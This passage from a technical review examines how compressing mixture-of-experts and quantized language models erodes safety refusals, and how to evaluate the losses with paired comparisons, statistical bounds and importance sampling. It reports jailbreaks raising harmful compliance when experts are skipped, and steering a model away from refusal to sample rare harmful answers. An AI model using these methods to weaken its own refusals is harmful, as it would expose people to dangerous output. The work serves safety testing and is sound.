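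Usage counts may also be a poor guide to refusal. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that the signals behind refusal differ from the routing signals. Experts linked to safety may still be useful to repair, since *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that repairing them strengthened safety.

Szentmiklossy and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*, compressed the experts in two models. The effects of compression on fairness and safety depended heavily on the share of safety data, and merging experts gave the least stable results. Some heavily pruned models seemed steadier on selected fairness benchmarks even though their answers had drifted further from those of the original models. A more direct test would delete the experts that ordinary text uses least and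 count the refusals that remain.

### Skipping experts without deleting them

*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested a related shortcut that speeds up a model by running only about two-thirds of the experts the router picks for each token. The shortcut skips the lowest-ranked experts for that token, so it tests the effect of removing small contributions rather than rarely used experts.

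Under a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, compliance with harmful requests rose from 46.6% to 65.0% in Qwen1.5-MoE, by 9.5 points in OLMoE, and by 6.6 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.8 points. When human raters counted only clearly harmful answers, the Qwen increase was 13.6 points. But two of the seven models in the main test became safer, and two showed no significant change. On plain harmful requests, Qwen1.5-MoE's compliance rate stayed the same.

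Skipping an expert removes its contribution and, in models that don't rescale the remaining weights, also shrinks the experts' combined output. Potraghloo and colleagues tested these effects separately. Shrinking the output without skipping experts raised compliance in all three affected models. Skipping experts while restoring the total weight raised it only in Qwen1.5-MoE, so only the results for that model are evidence that lower-ranked experts contribute something specific to refusal.

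The damage happens early in the answer. Of the 101 answers that became harmful in Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 differed from the original answer at the first token. When the three models ran all the chosen experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that, the change in compliance stayed between −0.6 and +1.3 points. This repair also kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed at the two moderate batch sizes reported. It can fail when a jailbreak dictates the opening words or places the harmful task later.

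### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

If experts can hold separate abilities, developers could put dangerous knowledge in a few of them and leave those out of the public version. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a way to do this, called REX. Earlier work pruned the existing weights behind harmful answers, but REX first tries to move the knowledge into those few experts.

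REX adds eight experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text activates more than ordinary text does. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router. Ordinary text is never routed to the new experts, so the original experts learn to process it without them. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a cleanup step that disrupts the remaining model's activations on hazardous text. The full model stays available to authorized users.

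The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts removed, no cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Cleanup only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| New experts removed, then cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Same, after fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
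| Cleanup only, after fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then removed | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Removing the new experts eliminated only 16% to 35% of the original models' accuracy above guessing, so the rest of the network still held much of the hazardous knowledge. The paper's headline drop of 48.4 points for Qwen3.5 is the difference between two versions that had both already undergone the cleanup. Attaching the new experts to the cleaned model raised accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, which shows that they hold enough knowledge to restore the ability. In Intern-S2, removing the same number of random original experts left accuracy almost unchanged, so the loss didn't come simply from having fewer experts.

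The main fine-tuning result, 42.8% accuracy for Qwen3.5, applies when the developer fine-tunes the full model and then removes the new experts. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. Fine-tuning a model without them brought accuracy back to 63.0%, even though the training data were ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. That is still well below the 78.8% for the model that had only the cleanup, so moving the knowledge makes it harder to recover but not impossible.

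The method also removes some legitimate knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the biology versions scored 4.0 to 5.6 points lower than the original models on MMLU. The ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but account for 57% to 75% of that drop. A version of Gemma 4 without hazardous cybersecurity knowledge lost only 2.4 points on MMLU, but its score on math problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%. Fine-tuning with the new experts attached and then removing them brought the math score back to 69.9%.

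## What evaluation would catch these losses?

Most of the losses described so far stayed hidden because the evaluations compared average scores. A better evaluation runs the original and compressed models on the same inputs and compares their answers one by one. This can still miss failures that are rare or confined to one kind of request, and the scoring method can create false differences, so further tests have to check for these problems.

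### Comparing answers one by one

Dutta and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should report distance metrics, which measure how far a compressed model has moved from the original, as well as capability metrics such as accuracy, because the compressed model is meant to replace the original. Across six ways of quantizing chat models, accuracy on seven tests changed by no more than about two points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Models with many flips also wrote worse answers in an open-ended conversation test.

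Their data show why gains and losses nearly cancel. Models are usually less certain of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so rounding changes a larger share of the wrong ones. After 4-bit quantization, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 changed 5.0% of the MMLU answers it had got right and 13.2% of those it had got wrong. Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. The quantized model then loses 30 right answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 become right, it gains 18. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 83 answers have changed.

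Flips can only be counted when answers are right or wrong. For other text, Dutta and colleagues proposed measuring the KL divergence, introduced earlier, between the two models' next-token predictions and averaging it over the text. On MMLU, KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.98 with flips.

Developers often publish a KL figure without saying how many decisions it represents. In October 2026, Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured the relationship on 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. Here a flip means that the most probable next token changed. Felicio compared KL with total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. If the original gives token v the probability p(v) and the compressed model gives it q(v), then:

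TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|, averaged over positions in the text

The flip rate was close to the total variation. Their ratio had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies, so a total variation of 0.04 means roughly 4% of token choices changed.

KL is harder to interpret because it grows with the square of a small disturbance, so a few large changes can dominate the average. Suppose compression produces a KL of 0.01 at every token of one text, and a KL of 1 at one token in 100 of another text and zero elsewhere. Both texts average 0.01, but flips roughly follow the square root of KL at each token, which averages 0.1 in the first text and 0.01 in the second. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed models across different base models and texts, the model with more flips had the lower KL in 11% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1%. With KL, this almost never happened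 when the base model and text were the same.

Neither KL nor flip rate shows whether the changed decisions improve or reduce accuracy. At the same KL on math problems and nearly the same flip rate, magnitude pruning lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

An average over ordinary text can also hide a lost refusal. Felicio proves that the top token can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half its lead in probability over the runner-up. If a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 99% and the runner-up 1%, changing the top token requires a total variation of at least 0.49. But if this happens at one token in 10,000, it may add only 0.00005 to the average. Developers therefore need to run the comparison on harmful requests and look separately at the first few tokens of each answer. The comparison takes one pass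 over the text with each model.

### Can the scoring method create a difference?

A paired comparison assumes that the scoring method makes the same errors on both models. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested this assumption on eight chat models with fewer than two billion parameters. They write the result of any such comparison as:

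measured change = true change + change in the scoring error

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests both before and after quantization, but afterward ten of its refusals contain none of the keywords used to detect refusals. The measured refusal rate falls by ten percentage points, although the model refuses just as often.

Their keyword list initially missed refusals that contained a curly apostrophe or began after the first 200 characters. After both faults were fixed, it showed a 4.7-point drop in refusals at four bits. After a correction based on human labels, the estimated drop was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points because some of the new answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

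The correction is itself uncertain because it rests on 100 labeled responses, and the two people who labeled them often disagreed. It also assumes that the automatic labels are equally reliable at each precision, which the sample was too small to check. Abbas and colleagues suggest that people label the responses whose outcome changed, at both precisions. The comparison depends on these responses, and checking them would take at most about 115 labels for six of the eight models.

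With LLM.int8(), an 8-bit quantization method, some flips depend on which other prompts are in the same batch. Shuffling 520 harmful requests changed the refusal label of 35 answers from SmolLM2 1.7B at eight bits, but only one at 16 bits. The overall effect of quantization was similar in both orders, so the average was more trustworthy than the individual flips. The 4-bit method tested didn't have this problem.

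The format of a multiple-choice test can also change whether quantization appears to help or hurt. On a test of recognizing false statements, 4-bit quantization raised the same model's accuracy by 9.8 points when the researchers scored each answer by its average token probability, but lowered it by 13.6 points when they asked the model for the letter of the right answer. Small models often choose a letter by its position, and quantization can change which position they choose most. A developer can easily detect this by repeating the test with the options in a different order.

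### The worst group beside the average

Paired totals can still hide a loss concentrated in one category of request. Suppose a model refuses 500 harmful requests, 50 in each of ten categories, and its compressed version answers 20 of them, all about fraud. The conditional flip rate is 4% overall but 40% for fraud.

Test images come with class labels, but when testing refusals, someone has to sort the requests by type of harm. This seems worthwhile because searches using requests about different harms found partly different sets of weights.

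However, the worst of many groups will look bad by chance. If compression gave every refusal a 5% chance of reversing, at least one of ten categories with 50 refusals each would lose six or more (12%) about one time in three. Some of the extreme bias scores for small social groups probably arose this way. The report should therefore include the worst result beside the mean, along with the number of requests used to measure it, and the developer should test that group again on new requests before acting on the result. The main drawback is that measuring each of ten categories as precisely as the overall rate takes ten times as many requests.

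### Refusals and over-refusals together

Some models pass a test of harmful requests by refusing everything. In Si and colleagues' comparison of methods, one baseline eliminated unsafe answers from Mistral 7B but also made the model refuse every harmless prompt in the over-refusal test.

Over-refusal can change a lot in individual models while the average barely changes. Across the eight models that Abbas and colleagues tested, quantizing to four bits raised average over-refusal only from 18.6% to 19.1%. But over-refusal rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

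With refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, a developer can estimate whether a model has become less cautious or worse at telling the two apart. Dhoka and colleagues repaired a pruned SmolLM2 separately with each of two mixtures of training data. The model refused 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of harmless ones after the first mixture, and 43% and 8% after the second. The bell-curve estimate applied earlier puts the separation between the two kinds of prompt at 1.48 for the first repaired model and 1.23 for the second. The second was therefore less cautious and probably also worse at telling the prompts apart, though each refusal rate comes from only 100 prompts.

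Incoherent answers need their own category because they are neither refusals nor usable help. Elluru and colleagues counted them separately in their vision-language model. After 4-bit quantization, the model refused 33.9% of harmful inputs, down from 39.0%, and only 1.9% of its answers were incoherent, so the drop in refusals was mostly a rise in compliance.

An over-refusal test requires a few hundred extra prompts. It can miss some unnecessary refusals, because a model may answer a familiar set of alarming-sounding questions and still refuse harmless questions on other subjects.

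### How many trials rule out a rare failure?

If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this "rule of three" to safety tests. The table uses the 520 requests in AdvBench as an example.

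| True failure rate | Chance that 520 trials show no failure | Trials needed to bring that chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | about 300,000 |

A perfect score on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost none against a rate of one in 10,000. The same applies to conditional flip rates. If all 90 of a model's refusals survive compression, the true flip rate could still be as high as 3.3%. If the 20 prompts that the cache diagnostic uses by default produce no flips, it could be as high as 14%.

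Distinguishing two small failure rates is harder than putting an upper limit on one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce this number, because prompts where they agree add no noise to the comparison.

These figures assume independent trials. Test sets often contain many variations on one template, which tend to succeed or fail together. If each template has m variations whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor of:

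1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. If an attacker makes 100 attempts and adapts each to the last reply, the attempts together count as one trial.

Repeated answers to one request also form a cluster. For Llama 3.1 8B, *The Instability of Safety* reports that a single answer matches the majority of 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and that using three answers raises this to about 95%. A majority is a lenient standard for safety, because a model that refuses 11 times out of 20 counts as refusing even though a user who asks twice will probably get an answer.

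Published results often leave out what a reader needs for these calculations. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a 0% failure rate reported without the number of trials or a rounding rule doesn't show that there were no failures. One failure in 300 trials would round to 0%.

Even a large sample can put a bound on the failure rate only for requests like those tested. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test sets match what attackers send.

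### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Brute-force sampling quickly takes a lot of compute as behaviors get rarer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) drew 1,048,576 samples to get a reference estimate for one rare behavior. The estimated rate, 0.0000124, corresponds to 13 occurrences.

*Importance sampling* reduces the cost by drawing from an altered distribution in which the failure is common, then correcting for the alteration. If the real model gives answer x the probability p(x) and the altered one gives it q(x), the estimate is:

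failure rate = average of (p(x) ÷ q(x)) × h(x), over answers drawn from the altered model

Here h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and an altered copy gives it half the time. Each occurrence gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. If 250 of 500 samples from the copy contain the answer, the weighted average is 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. Five hundred samples from the original model would most likely not have included the answer.

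Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for rare inputs rather than rare answers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often random text would make a small model choose a particular next token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They let each method run the model 65,536 times and checked its estimates against the true rates, which they measured with more than four billion random samples. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, was the most accurate.

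Their other approach fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated to values that had never occurred. It was less accurate but still better than plain sampling. Because it doesn't require finding an example of the failure, it would help with a hidden trigger that no search can find. However, the models had only one to four layers, the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, and the behavior was a single token, which is much easier to specify than a harmful answer in a real conversation.

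Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test set to predict how likely the riskiest request in a large deployment is to produce a given harmful output. They measured this probability, p, for each test request and extrapolated from the ten highest values. Their method assumes that −log p for the riskiest request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, if p is 0.1% for the riskiest request in 100 and 1% for the riskiest in 1,000, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more reductions by a third predict probabilities of about 4.6% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

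When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes for this kind of misuse, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Most of these tests predicted the probability of one fixed sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. The method also assumes future requests come from the same distribution as the test set, so it can't account for attackers who change their approach.

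In April 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made the altered copy by using the refusal direction described earlier to steer a model away from refusing. To keep the copy's answers plausible for the real model, they could blend the two models' predictions or return to the real model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

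Testing only one answer per request can miss rare failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it always chose the most probable token. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Errors by the automated judge could account for part of that figure. A judge that mislabeled one safe answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The corresponding figures for Phi-4 and OLMo 3 were 27% and 18%, so the judge probably errs less often than that, at least on their answers.

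Rewording mattered even more. In Phi-4, one request had an estimated harm probability below one in a million, but a paraphrase of it reached 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from another.

A developer could estimate the risk of the same requests before and after compressing a model. The method requires access to the weights and some harmful samples to tune the altered copy. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that finding these samples can itself be a rare-event problem, and instead trains the model toward the behavior using a smooth substitute for the harm label. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models consume extreme amounts of resources, without needing access to their weights, and reports that the estimate varies substantially with the distribution of prompts.

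### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Developers who produce many compressed versions of a model may want a quick way to choose which ones to test fully. Kadadekar proposed the Refusal Template Stability Index, which measures changes in how a model phrases its refusals. It combines how often the most common opening appears, how many openings are unique, how evenly the refusals are spread among openings, and how long the refusals are. In the audit of 51 model and format pairs, models that lost refusals tended to open the remaining ones in more varied ways.

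The index flagged all ten pairs whose refusal rates fell by at least ten points while their quality scores held or nearly held. It placed 23 of the 45 quantized pairs in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 pairs. Recomputing the weights with each pair left out in turn gave the same result, but the features and cutoff stayed fixed, and the data still included other versions of the left-out model. Even on new data, ten detections out of ten would leave considerable doubt, since the 95% interval for the detection rate extends down to 72%.

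The index may also have detected a change of software. It flagged all 11 AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints, which ran on different software from their baselines and account for seven of the ten dangerous pairs.

It doesn't save much work either. Computing it requires the model's answers to harmful requests, and a developer who has those can count the refusals directly. Flagging every pair whose refusal rate fell ten points would, by definition, have caught all ten. Changes in wording could still be a useful early sign when the refusal rate has barely moved, but that would need to be tested on models and software outside the audit.

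### Ranking components without losing the rare ones

The tests so far examine a finished model. A developer who wants to prevent the loss needs importance scores that don't average it away.

The simplest change is to score components separately on ordinary text, each kind of harmful request, and harmless requests that sound alarming. A component counts as unimportant only if it ranks low on all of them. Within each set, it also helps to report the largest effect alongside the mean. In the earlier example, removing part B raised the average loss by only 0.005, but its largest effect was 5. Maximums are noisy, and some of the millions of weights will score high by chance, so the developer should confirm the highest scores on separate inputs. Each additional behavior requires another scoring pass.

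Ablation results also need a random control, because removing almost any large set of parts does some damage. Li and Subramani matched each control to the circuit they tested, with the same number of parts of each type, and calculated:

necessity = (accuracy without the random parts − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ original accuracy

If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without random parts and 50% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.25. The same formula works for safety, with refusal rates in place of scores. Elluru and colleagues' supposedly safety-critical parts would have scored about zero, since pruning them did no more harm than pruning random ones.

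Removing one part at a time will still miss parts that back each other up. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads and therefore 523,776 pairs, too many to test. A faster approach is to remove larger and larger groups until refusals disappear, then restore the members one at a time. If two heads back each other up, as in the earlier example, restoring either one brings refusals back. The search can still miss backups outside the groups it tries, and if removing a group damages the whole model, the result is weak evidence about refusal. Each step therefore needs a test of ordinary ability and a comparison with removing a random group of the same size.

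### A test plan for one quantized chat model

Suppose a developer wants to serve an 8-billion-parameter chat model in four bits. Before testing, the developer decides how large a loss would block the release. The developer also finalizes the quantized weights, cache precision, serving software, chat format, default instructions and temperature that users will get. The 16-bit original runs in the same software with the same settings.

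Each model answers every safety prompt three times, and a request counts as refused only if all three answers are refusals. The original model repeats this whole test, because random sampling sometimes changes its answers from one run to the next. Without the second run, some of this ordinary variation would look like damage from quantization.

| Test | Inputs | Answers generated | What it detects | What it can miss |
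|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 2,000 | 4,000 | Lost abilities and flips | Lost refusals |
| Harmful requests | 1,000, in ten kinds | 9,000 | Lost refusals, overall and by kind | Failures on fewer than about 0.3% of requests overall, or 3% within one kind |
| Jailbreak versions of those requests | 1,000 | 9,000 | Weaker resistance to known attacks | New or adaptive attacks |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 500 | 4,500 | Over-refusal | Over-refusal on other subjects |
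| Importance sampling on the riskiest requests | 20 | 40,000 | Harmful answers as rare as about 1 in 10,000 | Other requests and wordings, and harm the judge overlooks |

The plan requires 66,500 answers, most of them for importance sampling. A developer with a smaller budget could run the other four tests first and stop if the model fails. People then label every answer whose outcome changed, along with a random sample of the rest.

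Suppose the original refuses 950 of the 1,000 plain harmful requests. The quantized model answers 25 of those 950 and refuses ten that the original answered, so the refusal rate falls only from 95% to 93.5%. If each of the 35 changes were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.7% of the time. In its second run, the original also answers ten of the 950 requests it had refused, so quantization probably causes about 15 of the 25 losses.

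Sorting the lost refusals by type shows that most are about cybercrime. The quantized model lost 16 of 95 refusals there (17%), but only nine of 855 elsewhere (1%), about as many as the original model loses when it is rerun. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 40 to 42 out of 500, so the model hasn't become less cautious in general.

The developer next tests 100 new cybercrime requests. If the loss recurs, the developer can use more bits, or can add refusals of such requests to the calibration data, which helped when Chhabra and Khalili pruned models. The developer then has to repeat the whole plan on the repaired model, with requests that played no part in the repair. For any category of request so dangerous that a failure rate of one in 1,000 would be unacceptable, the developer needs about 3,000 independent requests in that category alone.

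Kadadekar recommends that developers run quality and safety tests in parallel, rather than testing safety only when quality falls. The published results then have to identify the version tested. Kaur's reporting template for safety tests has 22 fields, including the number of trials, the number of failures and the correlation between related prompts, but none for numerical precision or serving software. A developer could complete every field for the 16-bit model but serve a 4-bit copy, and readers could not tell from the report.
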